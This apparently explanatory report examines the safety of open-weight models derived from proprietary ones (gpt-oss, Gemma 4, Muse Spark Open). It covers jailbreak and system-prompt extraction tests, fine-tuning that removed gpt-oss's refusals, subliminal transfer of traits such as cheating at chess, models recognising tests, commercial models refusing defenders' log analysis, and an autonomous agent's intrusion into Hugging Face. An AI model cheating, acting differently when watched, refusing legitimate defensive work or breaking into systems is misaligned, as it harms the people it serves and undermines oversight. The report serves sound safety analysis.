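OpenAI used deliberative alignment to teach gpt-oss to refuse, training it to reason about written safety rules before answering. OpenAI then tested both model sizes with prohibited requests, such as those for hateful content or illicit advice, and had another language model judge the answers.

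Both gpt-oss models generally scored within one or two points of o4-mini on an older set of requests. Nearly all of OpenAI's recent models pass that set, so the result means little. A newer set, Production Benchmarks, uses long conversations that are closer to real use. The gpt-oss models tended to do significantly better than o4-mini on this set, although gpt-oss-20b did worse on illicit and violent requests. All three models did about equally well against known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals, and on a test of social bias.

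Since gpt-oss sometimes did better than o4-mini, it can't simply have inherited o4-mini's behaviour. Gpt-oss came out almost four months later, and OpenAI may have improved its safety training by then. Size also seems to matter less for refusals than for recalling facts. Gpt-oss-20b was nearly as good as o4-mini at refusing but answered less than a third as many SimpleQA questions correctly.

Both gpt-oss models generally did worse than o4-mini on tests of conflicting instructions. A business that builds a product on gpt-oss can add its own instructions to every conversation, and OpenAI trained the models to prioritise system messages, followed by the developer's messages, the user's, the model's own earlier output and the output of tools. In one test, a user tried to extract the system message. In another, the user tried to make the model say "access granted" when the system message allowed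 this only if a secret condition was met. OpenAI says it would need more research to explain why the gpt-oss models did worse.

In practice, a business may find it harder to stop a jailbreak in gpt-oss by adding a rule to the system message. It can fine-tune the model to resist the jailbreaks it encounters, but that takes more work. Ranking system messages above user messages also offers less protection once the weights are public, because whoever runs the model writes its system message. The ranking can help a business limit what its customers get the model to do, but it doesn't restrict the business itself.

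OpenAI chose not to train the models' written reasoning to look acceptable, because its earlier research had found that such training could teach models to hide their intentions and still misbehave. The reasoning can therefore include false statements and language that breaks OpenAI's rules. OpenAI can filter or summarise the reasoning in its own products, and it advises developers to do the same before showing it to users.

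### Gemma 4 and Muse Spark Open

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* claims "major improvements in every category of content safety" over earlier Gemma models. The safety policies cover child sexual abuse material, dangerous instructions, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Google tested every model size with text and image prompts and found "minimal policy violations". It also found that unjustified refusals stayed low, which matters because a model could avoid all violations by refusing everything.

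Google ran these tests without safety filters, so the results describe the weights that people download. But it gives no violation rates for either generation, so readers cannot judge the size of the improvement. Google also says that Gemma 4 goes through the same safety evaluations as Gemini, but it does not print Gemini's results. A side-by-side comparison would show how similar the two models are, though even matching results would not prove that Gemma learned its refusals from Gemini.

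Meta's public claims about Muse Spark Open are similarly general. Meta says tests after the extra safety training showed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", and its announcement refers readers to the model card for detailed results. The most useful comparison would put the same harmful and harmless requests to Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Spark Open, both without guardrails.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives a rough baseline from the first version of Muse Spark, in April 2026. It describes tests of some behaviour in the model alone and some in Meta AI, the deployed system.

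| Test of the first Muse Spark | What Meta tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity requests (BioTIER) | Deployed system | Refused 98.0% |
| Requests about chemical agents | Deployed system | Refused 99.4% |
| Attempts to get help with hacking | Model alone | 9.0% succeeded |
| Attempts to get help with hacking | Deployed system | 8.2% succeeded |
| Jailbreaks by an attacker that adapts over several turns | Model alone | 44.6% succeeded |
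| Harmful tasks with several steps (AgentHarm) | Model alone | Complied with 26.0% |

The deployed system was only slightly better than the model alone at resisting requests for help with hacking, so most of that resistance was in the weights. For biology and chemistry, Meta tested only the deployed system, so the table doesn't show how much of the resistance was in the weights. Meta had rated the model's chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards. To lower it, the company relied on refusals, on detecting persistent misuse and on monitoring suspicious users over time. Only the refusals can be part of a download, which is a good reason to strengthen them before publishing weights.

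The jailbreak result suggests how much strengthening the safeguards needed. Muse Spark refused almost all direct requests about weapons, yet an adaptive attacker got prohibited content of some kind in nearly half of its attempts. The attacker succeeded in 31.7% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, 37.6% against GPT-5.4 and 81.7% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, which examined Muse Spark for Meta, found that the model recognised tests more often than any other it had seen. Meta's follow-up found that this recognition affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. If one of two related models recognises tests more often than the other, comparing their behaviour could be misleading even when the questions and settings are identical.

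### Which safeguards come with the weights

A downloaded model keeps the refusals it learned in post-training but comes without the company's guardrails. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* counts filtering pre-training data as another protection inside the model. Refusals are less durable than data filtering because further training can remove them.

Comparisons between open and proprietary models often mix protections built into the model with those added around it. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that scores models on refusing harmful requests and answering similar harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusals. The firm tests proprietary models through their makers' services but runs open models itself, without safety classifiers.

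This method is a sensible way to estimate what a person with bad intentions would encounter, but it is a poor test of whether an open model inherited its relative's refusals. A filter may have blocked some of the requests that the proprietary model appears to have refused, so an open model with the same weights could still get a lower score.

### Can a trait pass through unrelated text?

A student model trained on a teacher's answers can pick up the teacher's manner as well as its skills. In the 2023 imitation experiments, small models learned ChatGPT's confident style more easily than its knowledge. Developers can filter unwanted behaviour out of the training text. For Gemma 4, Google removed post-training examples that were toxic or unsafe, and examples in which a model misidentified itself. A model can learn to misidentify itself when its training text comes from another model.

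Filtering is harder if the trait doesn't appear in the text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can pick up a teacher's preference from data that seems to have nothing to do with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
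2. They delete any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without telling it anything about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats far more often than before. In the original experiments, this happened when teacher and student came from the same base model, but a preference for owls, for example, did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

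A simplified calculation suggests why the starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student begin with identical weights and the teacher's trait comes from a small change to them, $\Delta_T$. On any training text, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by roughly $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ records how much each output changes when each weight changes. One small training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by

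$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T$$

where $\eta$ is a positive step size. Multiplying the two changes together shows whether they point in similar directions:

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher and usually moves it closer. This is true whether the text is about cats or consists only of numbers. If the student started from different weights, its $J$ would differ and the calculation would no longer apply.

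The calculation covers one small training step, and real training takes thousands. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the condition directly by varying what teacher and student had in common. They used small models, mostly with 160 million parameters, and many combinations of training settings. They counted a transfer when a student was more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal than any of the comparison students trained on neutral numbers.

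| Teacher and student | Runs with transfer | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

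A shared starting model is therefore not strictly necessary, but without one the effect is usually tiny. Exceptions include an increase of 61 points between models with different starting weights and data order. Among larger models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between different families. Qwen students trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher named the teacher's favourite animal less often than before. For example, the rate for tigers fell from 8.4% to 2.6%.

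### How strong is subliminal learning in practice?

Even with identical models, the effect can depend heavily on the system prompt. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a Qwen student's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when training and testing used the same system prompt. It reached only 12.9% when the test had no system prompt.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained a whole model, so LoRA isn't always necessary. Their model was far smaller and they used a different training algorithm, either of which might explain the disagreement.

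More worrying traits than a harmless preference for animals can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained students on number lists from a teacher that cheated at a computer chess game. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never for those with men's names, although its training data contained neither names nor French.

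Some capability also passed from teacher to student. A teacher with extra training in counting letters answered unrelated questions, and training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. In all of these experiments, the teacher and student had the same base model, and the students acquired the trait only partially.

The trait a student learns can also differ from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop a preference that is similar but not identical to the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that experiments with an owl-loving teacher can't distinguish a student that has learned to like owls from one that is only more likely to mention them.

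These findings matter most for open models built on a proprietary model's base. If Meta fine-tuned Muse Spark Open on text from Muse Spark 1.3, the two would have the same base, and removing objectionable passages might not remove every unwanted trait. The risk is probably much smaller for Muse Glimmer, which is a different size from its teacher, and for Gemma if it learned from Gemini. Some risk may remain, especially with on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores text that the student wrote. Tang and colleagues found that this method passed on preferences more consistently and with less training than number lists did.

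### Does temperament run in families?

OpenAI says that gpt-oss has a personality like ChatGPT's but gives no measurements to support this. Research on Google's models suggests that related models can have similar personalities.

*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) examined text that resembles emotional distress, such as expressions of despair after a user repeatedly rejects a model's answers. Gemma and Gemini models produced much more of it than the other families tested. Such text doesn't establish that a model feels anything, but it is a distinctive behaviour for Gemma and its proprietary relative to share.

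The researchers traced the habit in Gemma to post-training. Gemma's base model was about as prone to it as those of Qwen and OLMo, but post-training made it more common in Gemma and less common in the other two. A small amount of further training then removed nearly all of it from Gemma.

Google may have used similar data or rewards to post-train both families, or it may have trained Gemma on text from Gemini. Either would explain the resemblance, and the outputs alone aren't enough to tell which is right. Subliminal learning is less likely, since Google has never said that the two families share a base model. The habit is also easy to remove, which suggests that a developer can change a model's temperament without changing much else. A similar temperament is therefore poor evidence that two models are related.

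### Knowledge the model never learned

Refusals stop a model from using what it knows. A developer can also limit what the model learns by filtering its data before pre-training, removing documents on a dangerous subject such as how to make a pathogen more harmful. The base model then has less dangerous knowledge for anyone to extract later.

Filtering the pre-training data still protects an open relative after its guardrails are removed, because its weights lack the filtered-out knowledge. An open model built on a filtered base inherits this protection, and a company that trains the open model separately can reuse the same filters, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's filters for gpt-oss. Meta credited the first Muse Spark's strong refusals on biological and chemical weapons partly to filtered pre-training data. Google filtered Gemma 4's data to reduce unsafe output and remove certain personal information,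 but its technical report doesn't mention weapons.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well the effects of filtering training data withstand further training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, removing text about biological threats from the training data for some of them. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge through further training. The filtered models resisted as many as 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what existing post-training safeguards withstood. They found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

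The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. This is a serious limit of filtering for open models like gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained to browse the web. The models in the study were also far smaller than Muse Spark Open, and a larger model might piece together more of the missing material from the remaining data. OpenAI hasn't published results for a gpt-oss model trained without the filters, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the filters made.

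Filtering training data should work better against knowledge that a model has to memorise than against skills it can build from ordinary material. A developer can remove descriptions of a particular pathogen without much harm to the model's knowledge of the rest of biology, but hacking relies heavily on general programming ability, which is one of the main things customers want. Distillation could also undo some of the benefit if the teacher learned from unfiltered data. Its answers may reintroduce material removed from the student's training data, so the developer would have to filter those answers as well.

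## How should an openly released model be assessed?

Companies test a new flagship for dangerous capabilities before they sell access to it. When they later publish the weights of a weaker relative, they can save work by reasoning from the flagship's results. Those results help them choose what to test, but they're a poor basis for deciding whether to release the model, because tests of a hosted model usually leave out what people could do with a copy of the weights.

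OpenAI and Meta have each published a safety framework, a set of rules that link measured dangerous capabilities to safeguards and release decisions. Both frameworks cover biological and chemical weapons and hacking. OpenAI's also covers AI that improves itself, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also covers loss of human control over AI. In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Meta rates a deployment "high risk" if it could substantially contribute to one of the framework's threat scenarios. OpenAI's level describes what a model can do, while Meta's applies to a model in a particular setting, so safeguards can lower Meta's rating.

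### Can a flagship's rating cover a weaker relative?

A company may test its flagship, judge the risk acceptable, and then distil a smaller model that scores lower on nearly everything. The smaller model would give an attacker less help, so its risk should be acceptable too. Meta reasoned this way about Muse Glimmer's hacking and loss-of-control risks.

Part of this argument has good support. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* found that scores on WMDP-Bio, a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, rose with size across five Llama 3 models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. A small student model should therefore have less knowledge of hazardous biology than its teacher, just as it has less factual knowledge of other kinds. Muse Glimmer fits this pattern. After direct tests, Meta gave it a chemical and biological rating of "moderate or lower" in its model card, *Muse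 Glimmer 30B*, whereas the first Muse Spark had been rated "high risk" before safeguards.

A model can be weaker than another on average and still be stronger at something dangerous. In Meta's tests, the first Muse Spark scored 9.8 points above GPT-5.4 on ProtocolQA, which covers laboratory protocols, but 12.3 points below it on using software for biological design. A company that relies on a relative's rating to assess an open model therefore needs evidence that the open model is weaker in each dangerous area.

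The flagship's rating may also depend on guardrails that the open model won't have. Outside testers found a handful of ways to get prohibited content from Muse Spark, and Meta fixed most of them in Meta AI before launch. If Meta made those fixes in the surrounding product, the weights still have the flaws.

People who have the weights can also train the model further. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared since its release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that even harmless-looking fine-tuning can weaken the safety training unintentionally.

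Better tools can make the same weights more dangerous. Meta reassessed Muse Spark in June 2026, when it added longer reasoning and teams of agents. It tested version 1.1 in July, when it gave outside developers access with tool use, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. The first Muse Spark completed none of the multi-stage attacks in a set run by the security firm Irregular. Version 1.1 completed one, according to Irregular's *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, though the model itself had also improved. Anyone can add new tools to a downloaded model, with no requirement to reassess it first.

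Finally, nobody can recall published weights, so the assessment has to hold for as long as people keep copies.

A flagship's assessment is the strongest evidence about an open model when the flagship passed without guardrails, after determined fine-tuning and with good tools, and the open model is much smaller. Meta's April assessment of Muse Spark doesn't meet these conditions, because Meta left out malicious fine-tuning on the assumption that users would have no access to the weights.

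### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used worst-case fine-tuning to test gpt-oss-120b before its release. They fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then measured what it could do. They assumed an attacker with technical experts, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computation, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They didn't try to improve the model at AI research, where they judged gpt-oss to be far from the High level.

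The team used reinforcement learning to reward answers that complied with unsafe requests. This easily cut the refusal rate to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA.

For biology, the team continued the reinforcement learning with a web browser, because earlier OpenAI work had found that browsing greatly improved results on such tests. The training data included public biology questions, OpenAI's own sets on chemistry and practical laboratory knowledge, and browsing tasks from its Deep Research product. In early experiments, gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team had o3 insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

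| Biology test | What it covers | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to look up | gpt-oss 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | o3 higher | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a threat | o3 higher | Level, within the margin of error |
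| TroubleshootingBench | Failures in unpublished protocols | o3 higher | Clearly above all three tested |
| Four SecureBio tests, average | Pathogens, virology, molecular biology and advanced biology | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |

The released model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it exceeded the expert baseline of about 20% on that test but remained below the expert baseline of 54% on ProtocolQA. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and having access to a browser, which means that much of the dangerous capability was already in the released weights.

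According to the paper's summary, fine-tuned gpt-oss "underperforms" o3. It did so on most of OpenAI's own tests, but not on those by SecureBio, an outside non-profit. This matters because o3 was below OpenAI's High capability threshold in biology, while OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High. A model about level with o3 may not have been far below the threshold.

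The team also looked for easy ways to raise or lower the risk. Taking the most common answer from many attempts didn't help the model. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets before pre-training gpt-oss, but this made no visible difference. O4-mini, which had no such reduction, did about as well as gpt-oss once the team had trained both to stop refusing. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of OpenAI's separate filters for hazardous text.

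For hacking, the team used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a prepared system and find hidden text. It trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The model had a terminal with security software and a browser, and the team blocked websites that contained solutions.

This training achieved very little. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. On five simulated networks, every model failed every time unless it got hints. Gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. In 74% of its attempts, it didn't try to browse. It mostly failed at general agent skills, misjudging how long commands would take, mishandling tools and giving up on promising approaches.

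Other methods added no more than four points. These included training gpt-oss on successful solutions by a precursor of o3, and having it choose among several possible next steps. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. That many attempts could be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably alert the owner of a live system.

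In the model card, OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or hacking even after this training. The conclusion rests partly on a comparison with o3, a proprietary model that was below High and that gpt-oss did not outperform overall. Because OpenAI ran both models on the same tests, and gave gpt-oss this training first, the comparison was much stronger evidence than a general belief that gpt-oss was weaker.

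Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their training sets were small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple tools and didn't try further pre-training on the biology documents that had been filtered out. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack, and some results had margins of error of several points. They also fine-tuned a near-final version of the larger model, not the exact weights that OpenAI published. The study gives a good estimate of what a capable attacker could have done in August 2025, but it doesn't set an upper limit on what gpt-oss could ever do.

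### What Meta and Google have disclosed

Meta has made several decisions about related models in 2026:

| Date | Model and setting | Meta's judgement | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark, inside Meta AI | Chemical and biological risk high before safeguards, moderate or lower after; other risks moderate or lower | Long report; no malicious fine-tuning |
| June | Muse Spark Contemplating, inside Meta AI | Acceptable for release in Meta AI | Report, with some tests repeated |
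| July | Muse Spark 1.1, also offered to developers | Released after new tests in each risk area | Report |
| August | Muse Glimmer, open weights | Moderate or lower | Model card; direct tests only for chemical and biological risk |
| October | Muse Spark Open, open weights | Met the thresholds for release | Announcement and model card; full report promised |

In April, Meta found that Muse Spark's biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting were well above human expert baselines. Meta could not rule out that deploying the model without safeguards would substantially help someone develop or use a chemical or biological weapon. It lowered the risk rating after accounting for safeguards, but most of these protect only the hosted product.

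Meta also put off a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help highly skilled groups develop new kinds of biological weapon. It considered other scenarios more relevant to a model that people could use only in Meta's own products, and said it would do the assessment when a future deployment required it. Publishing the weights of a more capable version seems a clear reason to do that assessment.

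Meta's executives had meanwhile cited risk as a reason to withhold some weights. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", according to Fortune (2025). In August 2026, Meta promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). After the release in October, Kitson reported that, according to Wang, Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons.

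Wang's policy is consistent with releasing Muse Spark 1.2's weights, because Muse Wonder had already surpassed it. But launching a better model doesn't make an older one safer, so if Muse Spark 1.2 was too dangerous to release openly while it was the flagship, Muse Wonder's launch alone wouldn't make its release acceptable.

Between April and October, Muse Spark became more capable, which would tend to raise the risk. Meta gave the open version extra safety training, and rival open models improved. Meta also began calling its rules the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" instead of the older name used in the April report. In the October announcement, Meta states that the open version met the framework's thresholds but doesn't explain whether the model, the safeguards or the rules made the difference. It also doesn't mention worst-case fine-tuning or the postponed assessment of new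 biological weapons.

Meta's promised full evaluation report had apparently not appeared by early December. Its most important result would be how Muse Spark Open performs after someone has trained away its refusals. The release came with ready-made support for reinforcement learning, according to PyTorch, and OpenAI used that method to remove refusals from gpt-oss.

Still, Meta discloses more than it used to. Özcan and colleagues note that in 2025 Meta released its most advanced open models without any public assessment against its own framework.

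Google's technical report on Gemma 4 covers content safety but not weapons, so readers can't tell how much the model could help someone build a weapon. The largest Gemma 4 model scores about as high on hard science questions as o3, the model OpenAI compared gpt-oss against. That score is a good reason to publish direct tests, though it doesn't show that Gemma 4 is dangerous.

### How much does one more open model add?

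The marginal risk of releasing an open model is the risk it adds beyond the models and tools people already have, since someone who can't get one open model can download another. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because the company would have no effective way to intervene after release.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models. On most tests, at least one existing open model was already close. OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned the rival models or given them the same tools, so the comparison probably underestimated what they could do. That would make gpt-oss's marginal risk look larger than it was, which strengthens the conclusion that the risk was small.

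Meta's April report has similar evidence about Muse Spark. Meta tested it and three unnamed open models on difficult steps in carrying out an attack:

| Area | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

On these figures, someone who already had model A would have gained little from Muse Spark's weights, except perhaps for chemical threats. The other two open models were far weaker, so this conclusion depends heavily on including the best open model in the comparison.

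Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single release, but small increases over many releases can add up to a dangerous level of risk. If each new open model is allowed to score 4 points higher than the last on a biology test, ten releases can add 40 points, even though no single increase looked important. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

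The argument also lets the least careful developer set the standard. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Every other company can then describe a similar release as adding almost no risk.

Test scores also leave out cost and convenience. Gpt-oss-120b needs far less hardware than DeepSeek R1, so more people could run a model with similar abilities. Running costs vary even more. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites AISI's estimates that a 100-million-token hacking run would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model is weaker, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run.

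### Who has to wait when a company withholds weights?

Commey argues that the value of withholding a model depends on whom it delays. A government agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal the weights, distil the hosted model or use a foreign one, while a hospital's security staff or the volunteers who maintain free software often can't. Withholding a model could therefore delay defenders longer than it delays the most capable attackers.

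In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its internal research models. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. This single case doesn't show how often refusals obstruct defenders.

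Commey's mathematical model assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute for a withheld model at a constant rate $\lambda$ per year, so its average wait is $1/\lambda$ years. The chance that it still has no substitute after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. If the model is worth $q$ units of capability to the group, releasing it immediately raises the group's expected capability at time $t$ by

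$$\Delta C = q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

In Commey's main example, sophisticated attackers have $\lambda = 0.95$ and $q = 1.10$, and defenders have $\lambda = 0.70$ and $q = 0.95$. The average waits are then 1.05 and 1.43 years, and the formula gives these gains:

| Time after release | Gain for sophisticated attackers | Gain for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 1 year | 0.43 | 0.47 |
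| 2 years | 0.16 | 0.23 |

For about the first seven months, release adds more to attackers' capability than to defenders', and after that the reverse is true. The table leaves out casual misusers, who have few substitutes and would gain almost the full value of the model at any date. They are the main reason to keep refusals in an open model, because someone acting on impulse may not bother to remove them, even though experts can.

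Commey then compares four policies, taking into account casual misuse, the general benefits of access and a one-off penalty for weights that nobody can recall. Higher welfare is better, so the policy with the least negative number ranks first. Commey also tests 2,048 combinations of assumptions, first within a main range and then within a wider one.

| Policy | Welfare in the main example | Best policy, main range | Best policy, wider range |
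|---|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages depend on which assumptions Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Safeguarded release's lead over controlled access nearly disappears when the range of assumptions is wider.

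Giving defenders the model first helps only if they act quickly. Suppose they finish deploying protection at a rate of $\mu$ per year and the public release comes after $\tau$ years. The chance that they finish before the release, and before sophisticated attackers find a substitute, is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

where $\lambda_S$ is the attackers' rate. With Commey's values of 2.5 for $\mu$ and 0.95 for $\lambda_S$, the chance is 72% for the best waiting period in the main example, which is 1.72 years. By the same formula, a wait as short as Mistral's 23-day preview of Large 4 would give defenders a 14% chance.

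The biggest weakness is that nobody has measured the most important inputs. Commey calls the values illustrative and lists six missing quantities, including how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute and how much harm newly equipped casual attackers would do. Published lags between proprietary and open models don't provide these quantities, because a model can exist for months before a particular group can use it effectively.

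Commey's framework also assumes that a substitute either fully replaces the withheld model or doesn't replace it at all, and that the rates are fixed. But attackers find substitutes sooner when other companies publish weights. If every company publishes because it expects the others to, their releases will make withholding pointless. The harm from an irreversible disaster is also an assumed input, so the result can't settle a disagreement about how likely or how bad such a disaster would be. The framework is more useful for identifying what a company should find out before a release than for choosing a policy.

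### What a company should test

A company should test the exact weights it plans to publish, without its filters, monitors or system prompt. It should then train the model to stop refusing requests and test it again, because people will do so within weeks of release. Comparing the two results also shows how much the refusals protect against casual misuse.

The company should next train the model as hard as it can in each dangerous area, as OpenAI did for biology and hacking. If it has the resources, it should train the strongest rival open models the same way, or its estimate of marginal risk will compare a trained model with untrained ones. A small developer may lack the skill to imitate a capable attacker and could mistake its own failure for evidence that the model is safe. An outside testing group with good training methods could do this training for several companies.

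Evaluators should give the model the best tools an attacker could get at the time, including a browser, a terminal, current agent software and several agents working together. They should also set generous token limits and publish them with the results, since these limits can greatly affect how a model does on hacking tasks.

A company releasing an open model should set limits on both absolute and marginal risk before it sees the test results. It should also require the model to fall well short of those limits, since tools will improve after the weights are out. Nobody knows how large that margin needs to be. Retesting older open models with new tools would give some idea. gpt-oss-120b would be a good first choice, because its weights haven't changed since August 2025 while agent software has improved a great deal.

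Commey suggests reopening a release decision when new foreign weights appear, running costs fall sharply, users remove the guardrails or promised defences don't arrive. Copies of a model that is already public can't be recalled if it does worse on a retest. But defenders can still be warned, and the company can be stopped from publishing a stronger successor on the strength of the old assessment.

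## How do laws and official codes treat related models?

How models are related matters little under most AI laws. The European Union, California and New York mainly use the amount of training computation to decide which models need the most thorough safety work, and training a distilled model takes far less computation than training its teacher. New York passed a rule for distilled models in 2025 but repealed it in March 2026.

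### The European Union's exemptions for open models

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Their providers must document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 exempts providers from the documentation duties if the model's weights are public and it has a "free and open-source licence".

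That exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the European Commission can designate other models because of their capabilities or reach. The provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude some licences that companies call open, such as those that require certain users to get a separate commercial licence. They probably exclude Muse Spark Open's licence, because Meta requires large companies to get a separate commercial licence.

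The guidelines also count everything a provider does after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Muse Spark 1.2, 1.3 and Muse Spark Open share a base, so the EU would probably treat them as one model, and Meta would update its assessment instead of starting again. Muse Glimmer had its own pre-training run, so it would be a separate model.

An outsider who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the original training computation. Training away a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Someone could therefore make an open model much more dangerous without having to assess the result.

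gpt-oss-120b was probably below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. OpenAI trained it for 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. If every chip had run at its full theoretical speed in 16-bit arithmetic, that would come to about $7.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and real training runs usually reach less than half that speed. OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss, the most thorough published assessment of an open relative, was thus of a model that the EU's presumption would probably not have covered.

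### When a model is "similarly safe or safer"

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed it in 2025, but Meta declined. Özcan and colleagues explain that the Code emphasizes pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to downstream users because developers can't easily monitor an open-weight model after release.

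The Code's safety chapter, which applies to systemic-risk models, lets a company treat a related model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have gone through the full risk process with an acceptable result. The company must also know enough about the reference model and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

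The new model then has to meet these conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- No known difference in design, abilities, behaviour, access or safeguards is likely to increase the risk.

The main benefit is that the company doesn't have to bring in independent outside evaluators for that risk, though it still has to assess the model itself. The provision applies to each risk separately, so a model could qualify for loss of control but not for biological weapons.

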